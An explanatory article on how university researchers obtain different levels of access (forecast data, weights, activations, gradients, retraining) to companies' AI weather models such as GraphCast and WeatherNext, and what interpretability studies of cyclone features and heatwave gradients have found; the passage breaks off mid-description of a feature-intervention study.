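# How academic groups get access to AI labs' forecasting models in order to interpret them

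## Forecasting models and what outsiders can see of them

A forecasting model is a trained AI system that predicts future states or events, such as tomorrow's weather, next month's demand for a product or the result of an election. Technology companies build some of the best forecasting models and decide what outsiders may see of them. University researchers often want to know how a model arrives at its forecasts. Interpretability, the field that studies this, mostly works by examining the computation inside the model, so an academic group's progress depends on what the company shares.

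The companies themselves do not always know why their models forecast well. In *WeatherNext* (2026), Google DeepMind announced a model that predicts how strong a tropical cyclone will become. The model uses data on a 28-kilometre grid, about a hundred times coarser than the grids traditional models use, and Google DeepMind said that how it forecasts so accurately is an open research question.

### How GraphCast makes a forecast

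Traditional weather forecasting solves the equations of atmospheric physics on a supercomputer. GraphCast, an earlier model from Google DeepMind and Google Research, contains no such equations. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (*GraphCast*, 2022) trained it on data from 1979 to 2017 in ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather by the European weather centre ECMWF. In their tests, it beat HRES, ECMWF's leading single forecast, on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time.

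GraphCast represents the weather at one moment as a grid of 1,038,240 points covering the Earth. Each point carries 227 numbers: six quantities, including temperature, wind and humidity, at 37 levels of the atmosphere, plus five more at the surface. That makes about 236 million values for a single state of the weather. The model takes in two states, the current one and the one from six hours before. (Lam and colleagues found that two worked better than one, and that a third did not help enough to justify the extra memory.)

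An encoder first maps these values onto an internal mesh of 40,962 points. The points of a latitude-longitude grid crowd together near the poles, so the designers avoided this by building the mesh from an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces. They split every triangle into four, repeated this for six rounds in total, and kept the connections from each round, so some connections join close neighbours while others span large parts of the globe. The model holds a list of 512 numbers at each mesh point.

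Sixteen layers of processing follow. In each layer, every connection combines its own numbers with those of the two points it joins and produces a message. Every point then adds up the messages that reach it and updates its list. For a connection with numbers $e$, running from point $s$ to point $r$, the two steps are

$$e' = \mathrm{MLP}([e, v_s, v_r]), \qquad v_r' = \mathrm{MLP}\left(\left[v_r, \sum e'\right]\right)$$

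where $v$ is the list at a point, the square brackets join lists end to end, and the sum covers all connections into $r$. MLP stands for a small neural network with one hidden layer; the two steps use different ones, and every layer has its own pair. The layer adds the results to the old values of $e$ and $v_r$ and passes them on. Thanks to the long connections, conditions over one ocean can affect the numbers held for another within a few layers.

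A decoder then maps the mesh back to the grid. Its output is the change over the next six hours, which the model adds to the current state:

$$\hat{X}^{t+1} = X^t + \hat{Y}^t$$

To forecast further ahead, GraphCast uses its prediction as the new current state and repeats the procedure. It produces a ten-day forecast in forty rounds, which take under a minute in total on one of Google's AI chips.

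### Weights, activations and gradients

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. GraphCast has 36.7 million of them, and they stay the same for every forecast. During training, the computer compared predictions with ERA5 data, then adjusted each weight slightly to reduce the squared error. It did this 311,000 times over about four weeks on 32 chips. Anyone who has the weights and the accompanying code can run, inspect and alter the model.

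Activations are the intermediate numbers that the weights produce from a particular input, so they differ from forecast to forecast. GraphCast's activations include the lists of 512 numbers at the mesh points, which total about 21 million numbers after each layer. If GraphCast has any internal representation of a cyclone, these lists are an obvious place to look for it. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) analyzes them in the full-size GraphCast, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026) does so in a smaller version with 10,242 mesh points.

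A gradient measures how much an output would change if some other number in the model changed slightly. Training uses the gradient of the error with respect to the weights, but a researcher can also compute the gradient of a forecast with respect to its inputs. If $y$ is the predicted air pressure over Jamaica and $x_i$ is the humidity at one point in the Caribbean six hours earlier, $\partial y / \partial x_i$ measures how strongly the forecast depends on that humidity value. A single backward pass through the network computes this gradient for every weather value in the two input states, about 471 million in total. Someone who can only submit inputs and read outputs would have to change the values slightly, one at a time, and rerun the model for each.

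### What "proprietary" can mean

A proprietary model belongs to a company that sets the terms for its use. GraphCast is proprietary by that definition, even though anyone can download it. Researchers care about how much access the terms allow, and Google's own weather models cover most of the possible levels of access.

Google supplies forecasts from WeatherNext 3, its current flagship model, and issues new ones every hour. Each forecast contains 64 alternative versions of the coming weather, with temperature at a resolution as fine as five kilometres. Researchers request a place on an allowlist, then query or download the data through Google's cloud services. They can compare the forecasts with the weather that followed and look for systematic errors, but they cannot choose the model's starting conditions or see its activations.

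Google's current rules place data for times at least an hour in the past under the Creative Commons licence CC BY 4.0, which lets anyone reuse it with credit. More recent data and forecasts of the future fall under separate real-time terms. The 2025 version, *GDM Real-Time Weather Forecasting Experimental Data Terms of Use* (2025), set the dividing line at 48 hours. It allowed any internal use and the publication of findings with a prescribed notice, but it restricted who could receive the raw data. It also excluded residents of Japan, South Korea, Indonesia and several sanctioned countries, which could cause problems for an international research group. Since most research on a model's behaviour uses past forecasts, the one-hour rule removes much of the difficulty.

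Another weakness of hosted data is that the company can retire it. Google deprecated the forecast datasets from GraphCast and its successor GenCast on 29 July 2026, according to its *Release notes*. A group that relied on those datasets has only the forecasts it saved, unless it has the weights and can regenerate them.

Google gives outsiders more access through custom runs of WeatherNext 2, the predecessor of WeatherNext 3, on its cloud. Users can supply their own starting conditions and set how far ahead the forecast runs, so a researcher could make the air in front of a storm drier and see whether the storm's predicted track shifts. New projects start with a quota of zero for the necessary chips, and Google has to raise it before they can run the model. The contract is a bigger obstacle, because it forbids cloud customers to reverse engineer the model, extract any of its components, or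 use the model or its forecasts to develop a competing product. Interpretability researchers often describe their work as reverse engineering, so a group that depends on hosted runs has reason to check whether its study would break that rule.

When a model's weights can be downloaded, researchers can read its activations and gradients on their own machines. They can also intervene, changing an activation while the model runs to see what it causes. They must still follow the licence. Google first released the weights of GraphCast and GenCast under CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, which requires credit, prohibits commercial use and requires anyone who shares an adapted version to use the same licence. A purely academic project can meet these terms fairly easily, but it gets harder when a start-up or a private weather company joins.

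Google has since dropped those restrictions. Ecosyste.ms' *GraphCast*, an entry in an index of open-source software, still showed the non-commercial licence in its copy of the repository's notes in February 2026. By August, Google listed the code under Apache 2.0 and everything else in the repository under CC BY 4.0, a similarly permissive licence. Its terms of service explicitly name the GraphCast and GenCast weights. Hugging Face's *DeepMind GraphCast*, a third party's repost of the weights on a model-sharing site, still carries the non-commercial terms, so Google's own page is the better source for the licence.

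The fullest access lets a group retrain the model. The GraphCast repository contains code for both training and running the model, and the ERA5 data is available from ECMWF under its own conditions. Retraining can help explain why a model behaves as it does. GraphCast's forecasts, for example, get blurrier at longer range. Lam and colleagues varied the number of six-hour steps over which training measured the error, and found that more steps improved the long-range scores but also increased the blurring. That kind of scoring favors smooth forecasts when the future is uncertain. Researchers with only one finished set of weights could not have made this comparison. However, each full retraining could take weeks on dozens of chips.

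Labs can also publish data while keeping a model's weights closed. Google DeepMind has published two of the datasets underlying WeatherNext 3: SatWeave, an hourly mosaic of images from five satellites, and PARDIG, a global reconstruction of rainfall. Outsiders can therefore study some of the data that went into the model and all of its forecasts, but not the model itself.

### How long outsiders wait for the weights

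Access to Google's weather models has also changed over time. GraphCast first appeared as a preprint in December 2022. Google DeepMind announced it on 14 November 2023, when *Science* published the paper, and Lam (2023) presented the open code in *GraphCast* as a way for scientists and forecasters everywhere to benefit. GenCast, which produces 50 or more possible futures where GraphCast produces one, followed on 4 December 2024 with a paper in *Nature*. The same day, Price and Willson (2024) announced the release of the model's code and weights in *GenCast predicts weather and the risks of extreme conditions with state-of-the-art accuracy*.

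Google published *WeatherNext 2* (2025) on 17 November 2025. At that point it offered forecast data and an early-access programme for custom runs. It released the code and weights almost nine months later, on 6 August 2026.

| Model | First paper or release | Announcement | Weights available | Licence for weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast (WeatherNext Graph) | December 2022 | 14 November 2023 | By the announcement | CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, now CC BY 4.0 |
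| GenCast (WeatherNext Gen) | December 2023 | 4 December 2024 | Same day | CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, now CC BY 4.0 |
| WeatherNext 2 | June 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 6 August 2026 | CC BY 4.0 |
| WeatherNext 3 | 31 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | No | None; forecast data only |

The August release was generous, with the full-resolution model, a small version that runs in a free online notebook, and the cyclone model that the US National Hurricane Center had used. WeatherNext 2 is also larger than GraphCast. According to a conversion of the weights on Hugging Face, it has four independently trained networks, each with 183.8 million weights, five times as many as GraphCast. Its mesh has the same 40,962 points as GraphCast's.

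Four weeks later, WeatherNext 2 was no longer Google's newest weather model. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026), published on 3 September, offered forecast data and better weather information in Google's products but did not mention weights. In late November, Google still listed only WeatherNext 2, GenCast and GraphCast as open models. Van Weelie (2026), in *Google Launches WeatherNext 3 and Lyria 3.5*, a summary for business customers, also describes the new model as not open source. Outsiders could therefore download the weights of Google's latest weather model on only 28 of the 383 days from 17 November 2025 to 5 December 2026.

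The dates only partly support the view that Google is becoming less open. Measured from a model's first paper, the wait for public weights has grown, but by less than the announcement dates suggest. Google created the GraphCast repository in July 2023, seven months after the preprint, and had released the weights by November at the latest. The wait was about a year for GenCast, and about 14 months for WeatherNext 2 if counted from the June 2025 date in Google's release notes. Google also now puts a model into Search and Maps, and sells access to it, well before researchers can get its weights.

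The releases may follow a simpler pattern, in which the weights are public by the day a journal publishes the research. This was true in all three cases, GraphCast (*Science*), GenCast (*Nature*) and the cyclone version of WeatherNext 2 (*Nature*). For WeatherNext 3, Google cites a technical paper from 2026. If the pattern holds, its weights will be public by the time a journal publishes the research. If WeatherNext 3 repeats the 262-day gap of its predecessor, its weights would be released in late May 2027. Three releases are not much to base a forecast on, so a research group with a grant to spend before then would be safer planning around WeatherNext 2.

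## Deciding how much access a research question needs

A research group can decide what access to request by stating its question, choosing a method that could answer it, and identifying the least access that method requires. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) recommend that companies grant only the minimum access a project needs and reserve more sensitive kinds for researchers they trust. A group that can justify each kind of access it requests is therefore in a better position than one that asks for everything.

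In a grant proposal, "understanding how the model forecasts heatwaves" could refer to several questions that need different kinds of access. Suppose a model correctly forecast a heatwave ten days ahead. A group needs only old forecasts to find out whether the model usually gets heatwaves right. To find out which parts of the earlier weather this forecast depended on, the group needs gradients or a great many reruns. To find out whether the model represents the high-pressure system behind the heat, and uses that representation, it needs to read activations and change them. To find out whether the model could have made this forecast without similar heatwaves in its training data, it has to train another model.

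### Five kinds of access

Bucknall and Trager sort access into sampling, fine-tuning, inspecting, modifying and background information (which they call "meta"). They read 66 AI safety papers from 2020 to early 2023 and interviewed 12 researchers. Their scheme covers language models built as transformers, the network design behind chatbots. They warn that it only partly applies to other systems, so it needs some adapting for weather models.

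Sampling means giving a model inputs and collecting its outputs. An archive of past forecasts offers less, because the company chose the starting conditions, but it is sometimes enough. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues used forecasts downloaded from Google to study how energy moves between large and small weather systems in GenCast, in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026). Selz and Craig had to supply their own starting conditions for *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023). For their follow-up, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), they also had to control the random numbers GenCast uses to generate alternative forecasts. They held these fixed so that two runs differed only in their starting conditions.

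Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training, on new data or with a new measure of error. One version of GraphCast, for example, had extra training on ECMWF's operational data after its training on ERA5. Researchers can also fine-tune a model as an experiment. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, did this with low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction to them. GraphCast's 16 processing layers contain 64 large tables of weights. For a table $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the corrected version is

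$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{r}}\,BA$$

where $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. Vonich and Hakim mostly set $r$ to 2, which by GraphCast's dimensions gives about 180,000 adjustable numbers, half a percent of the model's weights.

Inspecting a model covers its weights, activations and gradients. Bucknall and Trager mean the gradient of an error with respect to the weights. Weather researchers more often want the gradient with respect to the starting conditions, and they should specify this in a request to a company. Vonich and Hakim (2024) used such gradients in *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave from Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis* to find starting conditions that would have led to a much better forecast.

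Modifying means changing weights or activations while the model runs. A researcher might replace the activations at the mesh points around a storm with their average values, then check whether the storm vanishes from the forecast. As Bucknall and Trager point out, this can be informative even if the researcher never sees the original activations, so a company could in principle allow it without revealing them.

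Background information includes the training data, copies of the model saved partway through training, and related models that differ in one respect. Weather researchers often have the training data, because many of these models were trained on the public ERA5 dataset. Huawei's Pangu-Weather also comes as four separate networks, for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, which are easy to compare. With the training data and a published design, a group can train its own variant. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), for example, removed the strongest tropical cyclones from the training data to see whether a model could still forecast them. Missing information can invalidate a study's conclusions. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who attributed a language model's behaviour to a type of training, then learned after publication that the model had never had it.

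Interpretability required the most access of any field in the study, and researchers often needed both to inspect and to modify the model. Of the 25 interpretability papers, 14 examined models built by the researchers' own organisation, nine used open-source models and two used a mixture. None relied on a company's interface alone. The sample leans towards company research because the search started with publications from five AI organisations and then added papers that cited them. However, the interviews also suggest that interpretability needs extensive access. One researcher said that for interpretability "you'd need everything", and seven interviewees, all mainly academics, said that access often determined which projects they took on.

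It helps to be able to change a model's activations as well as inspect them. A researcher inspecting them can find a pattern that appears whenever there is a cyclone, but the rest of the network might not use that pattern. Changing it and rerunning the model shows whether the forecast depends on it.

### Information and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a coarser scale. Access Level 1 combines black-box access (inputs and outputs only) with minimal information about the model. Level 2 combines grey-box access (some internal values as well) with substantial information. Level 3 combines white-box access (including activations, gradients and flexible fine-tuning) with comprehensive information.

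The scale is meant for outside evaluators who check whether a new AI model could, for example, help someone carry out a cyberattack, and it fits interpretability less well. Its general description of grey-box access includes viewing activations, but its list of what Level 2 provides omits them and offers fine-tuning, output probabilities and more control over sampling. An interpretability group that agreed to "Level 2" might therefore not get the activations it needs. No level includes training a model from scratch. An agreement that lists the exact values and operations the group needs is safer than one that names a level.

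Charnock and colleagues also treat model access, information and time as separate dimensions, and more of one doesn't generally make up for too little of another. In their example, some hidden flaws are very hard to detect from outputs, even for evaluators who have the full training data. Deeper access also usually takes more time to use.

All three levels assume at least 20 business days. Evaluators have often had less. For example, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had under a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Academic research takes longer. Vonich and Hakim published three papers on closely related gradient methods between June 2024 and November 2026, and the later ones changed the interpretation of the first. A group whose access ended after four weeks would have had only the first interpretation.

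### From question to access

| Question | Method | Smallest access | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the forecasts have realistic physical properties? | Study archived forecasts | Forecast data | Chen and colleagues |
| Do tiny changes at the start grow as they do in the atmosphere? | Change the inputs and rerun | Sampling, with chosen inputs and fixed random numbers | Selz and Craig |
| Which starting conditions would have given a better forecast? | Follow gradients back to the inputs | Inspecting (gradients) | Vonich and Hakim |
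| Could a change to the model remove the same error? | Fine-tune on the same forecast | Fine-tuning with a chosen measure of error | Vonich and Hakim |
| Does the model represent cyclones internally? | Decode the activations | Inspecting (activations) | Sparse autoencoder studies |
| Does the forecast depend on that representation? | Change the activations and rerun | Inspecting and modifying | Intervention studies |
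| Did the model need certain examples in training? | Retrain without them | Training data, model design and computing | Sun and colleagues |

A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network that rewrites a forecasting model's activations as combinations of a few features, some of which may be recognisable. Training one requires activations from many forecasts, so a handful of samples from the lab isn't enough.

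Anyone who has the weights and working code can attempt the work in every row except the last. Retraining may not require the company's weights, as long as the design is public and the group can pay for the computing. An interface to a closed model could supply many of the other kinds of access, but only if the company builds the functions for them.

### Testing a model through its forecasts

In the atmosphere, tiny disturbances grow very quickly, first in thunderstorms and then at larger and larger scales. This is the butterfly effect, and on the standard view it limits detailed forecasts to about two weeks. Selz and Craig wanted to know whether Pangu-Weather reproduces it. They took ECMWF's estimates of the uncertainty in the weather on 26 June 2021, shrank them to 0.1% of their size, and added them to the starting conditions. Then they ran several slightly different forecasts for three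 days in both Pangu-Weather and ICON, a physics-based model from Germany. They measured how far the forecasts drifted apart by

$$\mathrm{DKE} = \mathrm{var}(u) + \mathrm{var}(v)$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the eastward and northward winds roughly nine kilometres up, and the variance is taken across the forecasts.

In ICON, the differences grew sharply within hours. In Pangu-Weather, they grew only 3.1-fold in three days, similar to the 2.3-fold growth from full-sized uncertainties, and ended about five orders of magnitude below ICON's. Taken at face value, Pangu-Weather's behaviour implies that better and better measurements would extend forecasts without limit. Each AI run took 16 processor-core hours, but the most detailed ICON run took 1.3 million, so even a test that uses only a model's outputs can require a lot of computing if it needs a good physical model for comparison.

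The 2026 follow-up shows how easily such a test can mislead. Selz and Craig examined six AI models, including GraphCast and GenCast, and some appeared to show rapid growth. But the differences didn't cluster in rainy areas the way they do in ICON. When Selz and Craig switched from a graphics chip to an ordinary processor, the rapid growth disappeared in FourCastNet, a model from Nvidia, and NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines physics with AI. In GraphCast, the differences shrank to about a fifth of their size. Selz and Craig concluded that the growth came from numerical noise. A group using a hosted model might not be able to switch processors, and could easily have reported the noise as a discovery.

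Selz and Craig suspected that the training data caused the missing butterfly effect, since models with very different designs had the same problem. Their experiments could not confirm this, because that required changing the training data and checking whether the problem remained.

### Retraining to find a cause

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, did this with Lorenz 96, a simple set of equations that behaves a bit like weather. Their version has eight slow variables for large-scale circulation and 256 fast ones for small-scale processes. They trained 12 networks with the same design and measure of error, half to predict the future and half to predict the past. Some networks received only the slow variables and others received all of them, at intervals of 1, 5 or 10 time steps.

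Networks given only the slow variables at long intervals forecast well and showed no butterfly effect, like real AI weather models. They could also predict the past, which the full equations can't do in practice because small errors grow too fast when time runs backwards. Networks given all the variables at short intervals behaved much more like the equations, with rapid error growth, but their forecasts were about seven times worse.

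Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the coarse training data, which leaves out fast, small-scale processes. Errors in the large-scale weather grow partly through these processes. A network trained without them can still learn their average effect without reproducing the rapid error growth that comes with them.

The researchers found a similar trade-off in the released Pangu-Weather networks. The 24-hour network gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days but shows no butterfly effect, while the one-hour network shows something like it but gives useful forecasts for only 2.0 days. They count a forecast of the pressure pattern as useful while the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal is at least 0.6. This evidence is weaker than the experiment on the toy equations, where the researchers controlled exactly what data each network received. The one-hour network has to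 run 24 times to cover a day, so its errors have more chances to build up, and it also generates small-scale variation that ERA5 barely contains.

Sun and colleagues removed the strongest cyclones from a model's training data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite this study, along with others, as evidence that AI models struggle with unprecedented extremes, but also credit it with showing that a model can learn from similar events in other regions. So a model may need to have trained on violent storms, though not necessarily ones from the region it is forecasting.

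Even good scores on real storms can't settle this question. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on 178 tropical cyclones. Both of the operational AI models it examined improved on ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by a larger margin near cyclones than across the globe. But these models were trained on decades of real cyclones, so their scores are weak evidence of how they would forecast a storm more violent than any in that data. Removing the strong storms from the training data creates that situation deliberately.

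Retraining can show that certain data mattered, but not which computation in the network used it. It also produces a different model, so a group that trains a lookalike of a closed model learns about models of that type and has to argue separately that the company's model behaves the same way.

### Tracing a heatwave back to its starting conditions

In late June 2021, a record heatwave struck the Pacific Northwest of North America. Vonich and Hakim asked how far ahead GraphCast could have forecast it with better starting conditions. They ran the model from ERA5, measured the error $\mathcal{L}$ against what actually happened, and computed the gradient of the error with respect to the input. Then they changed the input slightly in the direction that reduced the error, and repeated:

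$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the starting state after $i$ rounds and $\eta$ controls the size of each change. In their next paper, they report that the ten-day error fell by 85% and that some improvement lasted for about 22 days.

The new starting conditions might have improved the forecast because they were closer to the true state of the atmosphere, or because they contained errors that happened to cancel GraphCast's own. Vonich and Hakim tried the same starting conditions in Pangu-Weather and found a comparable improvement, which suggested that GraphCast's errors played little part.

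That reading hasn't held up well. In *On the robustness of AI model forecast skill and initial condition uncertainty*, Miyawaki, Fei and colleagues (2025) fed these and another published set of starting conditions to eight AI models and got very uneven results. They also ran 1,000 forecasts in NeuralGCM and found that many different starting conditions led to an accurate forecast, possibly because errors cancelled. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) then repeated their own experiment for 732 starting times in 2020. GraphCast's ten-day error fell by 86% on average, and at least 77% every time. In Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at only 21%, on day four, so much of the benefit was evidently specific to GraphCast.

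Their 2026 study makes the problem explicit. Vonich and Hakim left the starting conditions alone and fine-tuned GraphCast to fit the same weather, and the forecasts improved by a similar amount. Next they adjusted both at once for 36 dates, with 11 settings that ranged from mostly changing the model to mostly changing the input. Again the improvements were similar. If $W$ stands for the weights and $\delta$ for a small correction,

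$$\mathcal{L}(x + \delta x,\; W) \approx \mathcal{L}(x,\; W + \delta W)$$

and the error alone can't tell a researcher which correction is the right one. This is why a correct forecast doesn't show which mechanism produced it: quite different combinations of input and computation can arrive at the same weather. Meteorologists ran into the same ambiguity with physics-based models long ago.

Vonich and Hakim had some success in separating errors in the starting conditions from errors in GraphCast by using Pangu-Weather as a check. They accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it improved both models' forecasts. Otherwise, they allowed only the change to GraphCast's weights. The gap between the two models' average improvements narrowed from 64% to 10%, while GraphCast's forecasts stayed about as good as before. The check only required running Pangu-Weather on chosen inputs and seeing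 its forecasts, so a closed model that allows custom starting conditions could be used the same way alongside an open one. However, both models were trained on ERA5 and may share some errors, so agreement between them doesn't prove that the starting conditions are right.

Gradients can still be physically meaningful, especially over short periods. *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025) describes a study of cyclone Xynthia in which an AI model's gradients for a forecast 36 hours ahead closely resembled those from a physics-based model. The same paper used gradients through NeuralGCM to construct a heatwave 3.7°C hotter than the extremes in a 75-member ensemble. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona and obtained a storm that turned west like Hurricane Sandy, with a central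 pressure more than 20 hPa lower. These results show what a model would forecast, but not whether the atmosphere could behave that way. Gradients with respect to the input also reveal nothing about the network's intermediate steps.

### When forecast skill is all that matters

Many users don't care how a model works. A wind-farm operator can compare last year's forecasts with last year's wind and decide whether to trust the model. From this point of view, testing the model's outputs is enough, and academics have little reason to ask for more access.

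A weather model can forecast well without being physically realistic. Chen and colleagues found that GenCast and two other models get the transfer of energy from small to large scales wrong, yet still forecast skilfully. In experiments by Hassanzadeh and colleagues, the more physically realistic networks made worse forecasts. Pangu-Weather doesn't reproduce the butterfly effect, but this makes little difference for now, and a user who rejected the model as unphysical would have lost good forecasts. Selz and Craig found that its errors grow fairly realistically from today's levels of uncertainty, and that the butterfly effect would take over only once that uncertainty fell to 10–20% of its current level.

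The argument is weaker where models have little track record, since nobody can check a model against a storm that hasn't happened yet. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) reported that physics-based models outperform AI models on record-breaking extremes, where a bad forecast can do the most damage. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also raise the possibility that unrealistic error growth could spoil probability forecasts several weeks ahead, but leave the question open.

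Output tests are enough for someone who only wants accurate forecasts of everyday weather a few days ahead. They aren't enough for unprecedented events, but that alone doesn't justify a request for activations, since the experiment Sun and colleagues designed for that problem relied on retraining. Charnock and colleagues do cite studies of language models in which white-box methods exposed harmful behaviour that input-output tests had missed. A group that promises a weather company more reliable forecasts in return for access to its model's internals should be ready to explain what it could find there that retraining and output tests would miss.

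## What researchers have learned with full access to a model's internals

Most of what outsiders know about the internals of forecasting models comes from GraphCast, because anyone can download its weights. Much of this research builds on *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, a December 2025 study by Theodore MacMillan and Nicholas Ouellette of Stanford University. They asked whether GraphCast's activations represent familiar phenomena such as tropical cyclones, and whether its forecasts depend on those representations.

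### Finding a cyclone inside GraphCast

MacMillan and Ouellette ran GraphCast on ERA5 weather data from 1979 to 2019, making one six-hour forecast from each starting time, and saved the activations at the mesh points. They focused on layer 8, halfway through the 16 processing layers. That layer alone produced 2.39 billion lists of 512 numbers. GraphCast doesn't normally output its activations, so the researchers needed the model's weights, as well as code they could modify to save the activations.

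A single number in these lists often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks instead for features, patterns that recur across many places and times. If $v$ is the list at one mesh point, the SAE computes

$$\alpha = \mathrm{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(v - b)\right), \qquad \hat{v} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\alpha + b$$

The first weight matrix, $W_{\text{enc}}$, turns the 512 numbers into 4,096. TopK keeps the $k$ largest, here 32, and sets the rest to zero. Each of the 4,096 columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature, a direction in the space of activations. The reconstruction $\hat{v}$ is the sum of the 32 selected features, each multiplied by its strength in $\alpha$, plus a constant $b$. Training adjusts $W_{\text{enc}}$, $W_{\text{dec}}$ and $b$ to bring $\hat{v}$ close to $v$, without using labels for phenomena such as cyclones.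 Since the SAE can use only 32 features at a time, it does best when each one captures a common pattern in the activations.

Some features never make the top 32, so MacMillan and Ouellette added a second term to the training error that brings them back into use. They also tried 16 to 256 active features and dictionaries of 2,048 to 16,384 features. This step required only the saved activations, though the error leveled off only with at least 20 years of weather data.

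To find a cyclone feature, they used a public dataset in which volunteers had outlined cyclones on weather maps. For every feature, they trained a simple classifier to predict from its strength at a mesh point whether a cyclone was there. They scored each classifier by

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where $P$ is the share of its cyclone predictions that were right and $R$ is the share of real cyclone points that it caught. The best feature, number 3243, scored 0.48, and the best single activation scored 0.01. A score of 0.48 is far from perfect, but cyclones cover only about one mesh point in 10,000, and the feature followed individual storms such as Hurricane Ida in 2021.

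Other phenomena gave weaker results. For atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air, a single activation scored 0.30, which was competitive with the SAEs. None of the SAEs had a good feature for atmospheric blocking, where a high-pressure system stays in place for days; the best score was 0.1. Since blocking often causes heatwaves, a group studying heatwaves this way can't assume it will find the feature it needs.

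Two more features followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which GraphCast neither receives nor predicts. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model infers the ice from other variables, but they showed only a correlation. Ice extent varies with the seasons, and GraphCast receives the time of year as an input, so a feature that tracked only the season could match the ice fairly well.

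Some patterns would appear in any network that processed weather data, because the weather has daily and yearly cycles. As a control, the researchers replaced GraphCast's trained weights with random ones and trained another SAE on the resulting activations. Its features also had daily and seasonal cycles, but the most active ones tended to mark fixed regions of the globe instead of following the weather. The researchers compared the features by eye, so the result is better evidence that training produced weather-like features in general than it is for any particular feature. The control needs the model's code but not its trained weights, so a company could allow it without revealing what its model had learned.

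### Changing the cyclone during a forecast

To find out whether the forecast depends on feature 3243, MacMillan and Ouellette changed it while GraphCast forecast Hurricane Ida. An SAE never reconstructs activations exactly, and swapping $\hat{v}$ for $v$ would disturb the forecast even if nobody touched a feature. They therefore scaled the feature in the reconstruction and added the leftover error, $v - \hat{v}$, back in. The result simplifies to

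$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \gamma\,\alpha_j\,w_j$$

where $w_j$ is the feature's direction, $\alpha_j$ is its strength at that point, and $\gamma$ is the size of the change. With $\gamma = 0.1$, for example, the feature is 10% stronger and everything else at that layer stays the same.

The forecast began on 28 August 2021, as Hurricane Ida started to strengthen rapidly, and ran for ten days. The researchers changed the feature at layer 8 in all 40 steps, so they needed code that could overwrite activations repeatedly during a forecast. Strengthening or weakening the feature did the same to the hurricane but left its track roughly unchanged. The largest increase, 50%, produced a physically impossible runaway storm.

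They then checked whether the altered storms were physically plausible. Around the eye of a hurricane, the inward push of the pressure difference should roughly balance the outward forces on the rotating air:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{u^2}{r} + f u$$

Here $Z$ is the height of a surface of constant pressure, $r$ is the distance from the eye, $u$ is the speed of the wind around the eye, $g$ is gravity and $f$ measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. For moderate changes, the winds in the forecast matched those implied by the pressure. Checks on the conservation of mass and on the vertical balance between pressure and the weight of the air gave similar results. All of these checks required only the altered forecasts, not access to the model's internals.

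The pressure changed to match the wind, which is good evidence that the whole model keeps wind and pressure balanced in its storms. It is weaker evidence that feature 3243 represents a complete concept of a cyclone, because the feature may have made an unbalanced change at layer 8 that the eight later layers corrected, a possibility MacMillan and Ouellette raise.

### How far to trust a feature's label

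Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, reused the SAE from the Stanford study and found that the features with the clearest meanings aren't always the ones that matter. Some of the SAE's features stay active at the same mesh points whatever the weather. MacMillan and Ouellette had regarded these as unwanted side effects of GraphCast's design, in which only some mesh points have long-range connections.

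Gu and Last identified these features by shifting the weather east or west by five different angles before giving it to GraphCast. Six features stayed in the same place on the mesh every time. Removing one of them raised the error in 48-hour forecasts of the pressure pattern about five kilometres up by 19%, averaged over six starting dates, while removing an ordinary feature of similar coverage made almost no difference. Most of the other features fixed to the mesh had smaller effects, but keeping only the meteorologically meaningful features would have meant discarding one that the forecast depended on.

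They also worked in the other direction, starting with features that had a physical label. GraphCast tends to underestimate how fast some cyclones strengthen. Gu and Last labelled features by checking which weather variable was most unusual where each was active, and picked one associated with convection (strongly rising air) and one with vorticity (spin) at low levels. In forecasts of seven rapidly strengthening cyclones, they changed the features near the storm by

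$$a' = a + (s - 1)\max(a - a_{\text{normal}},\, 0)$$

where $a$ is a feature's strength and $a_{\text{normal}}$ is its usual strength at that place and time of year without a storm. Setting $s$ to 0 removes the excess, and values above 1 amplify it.

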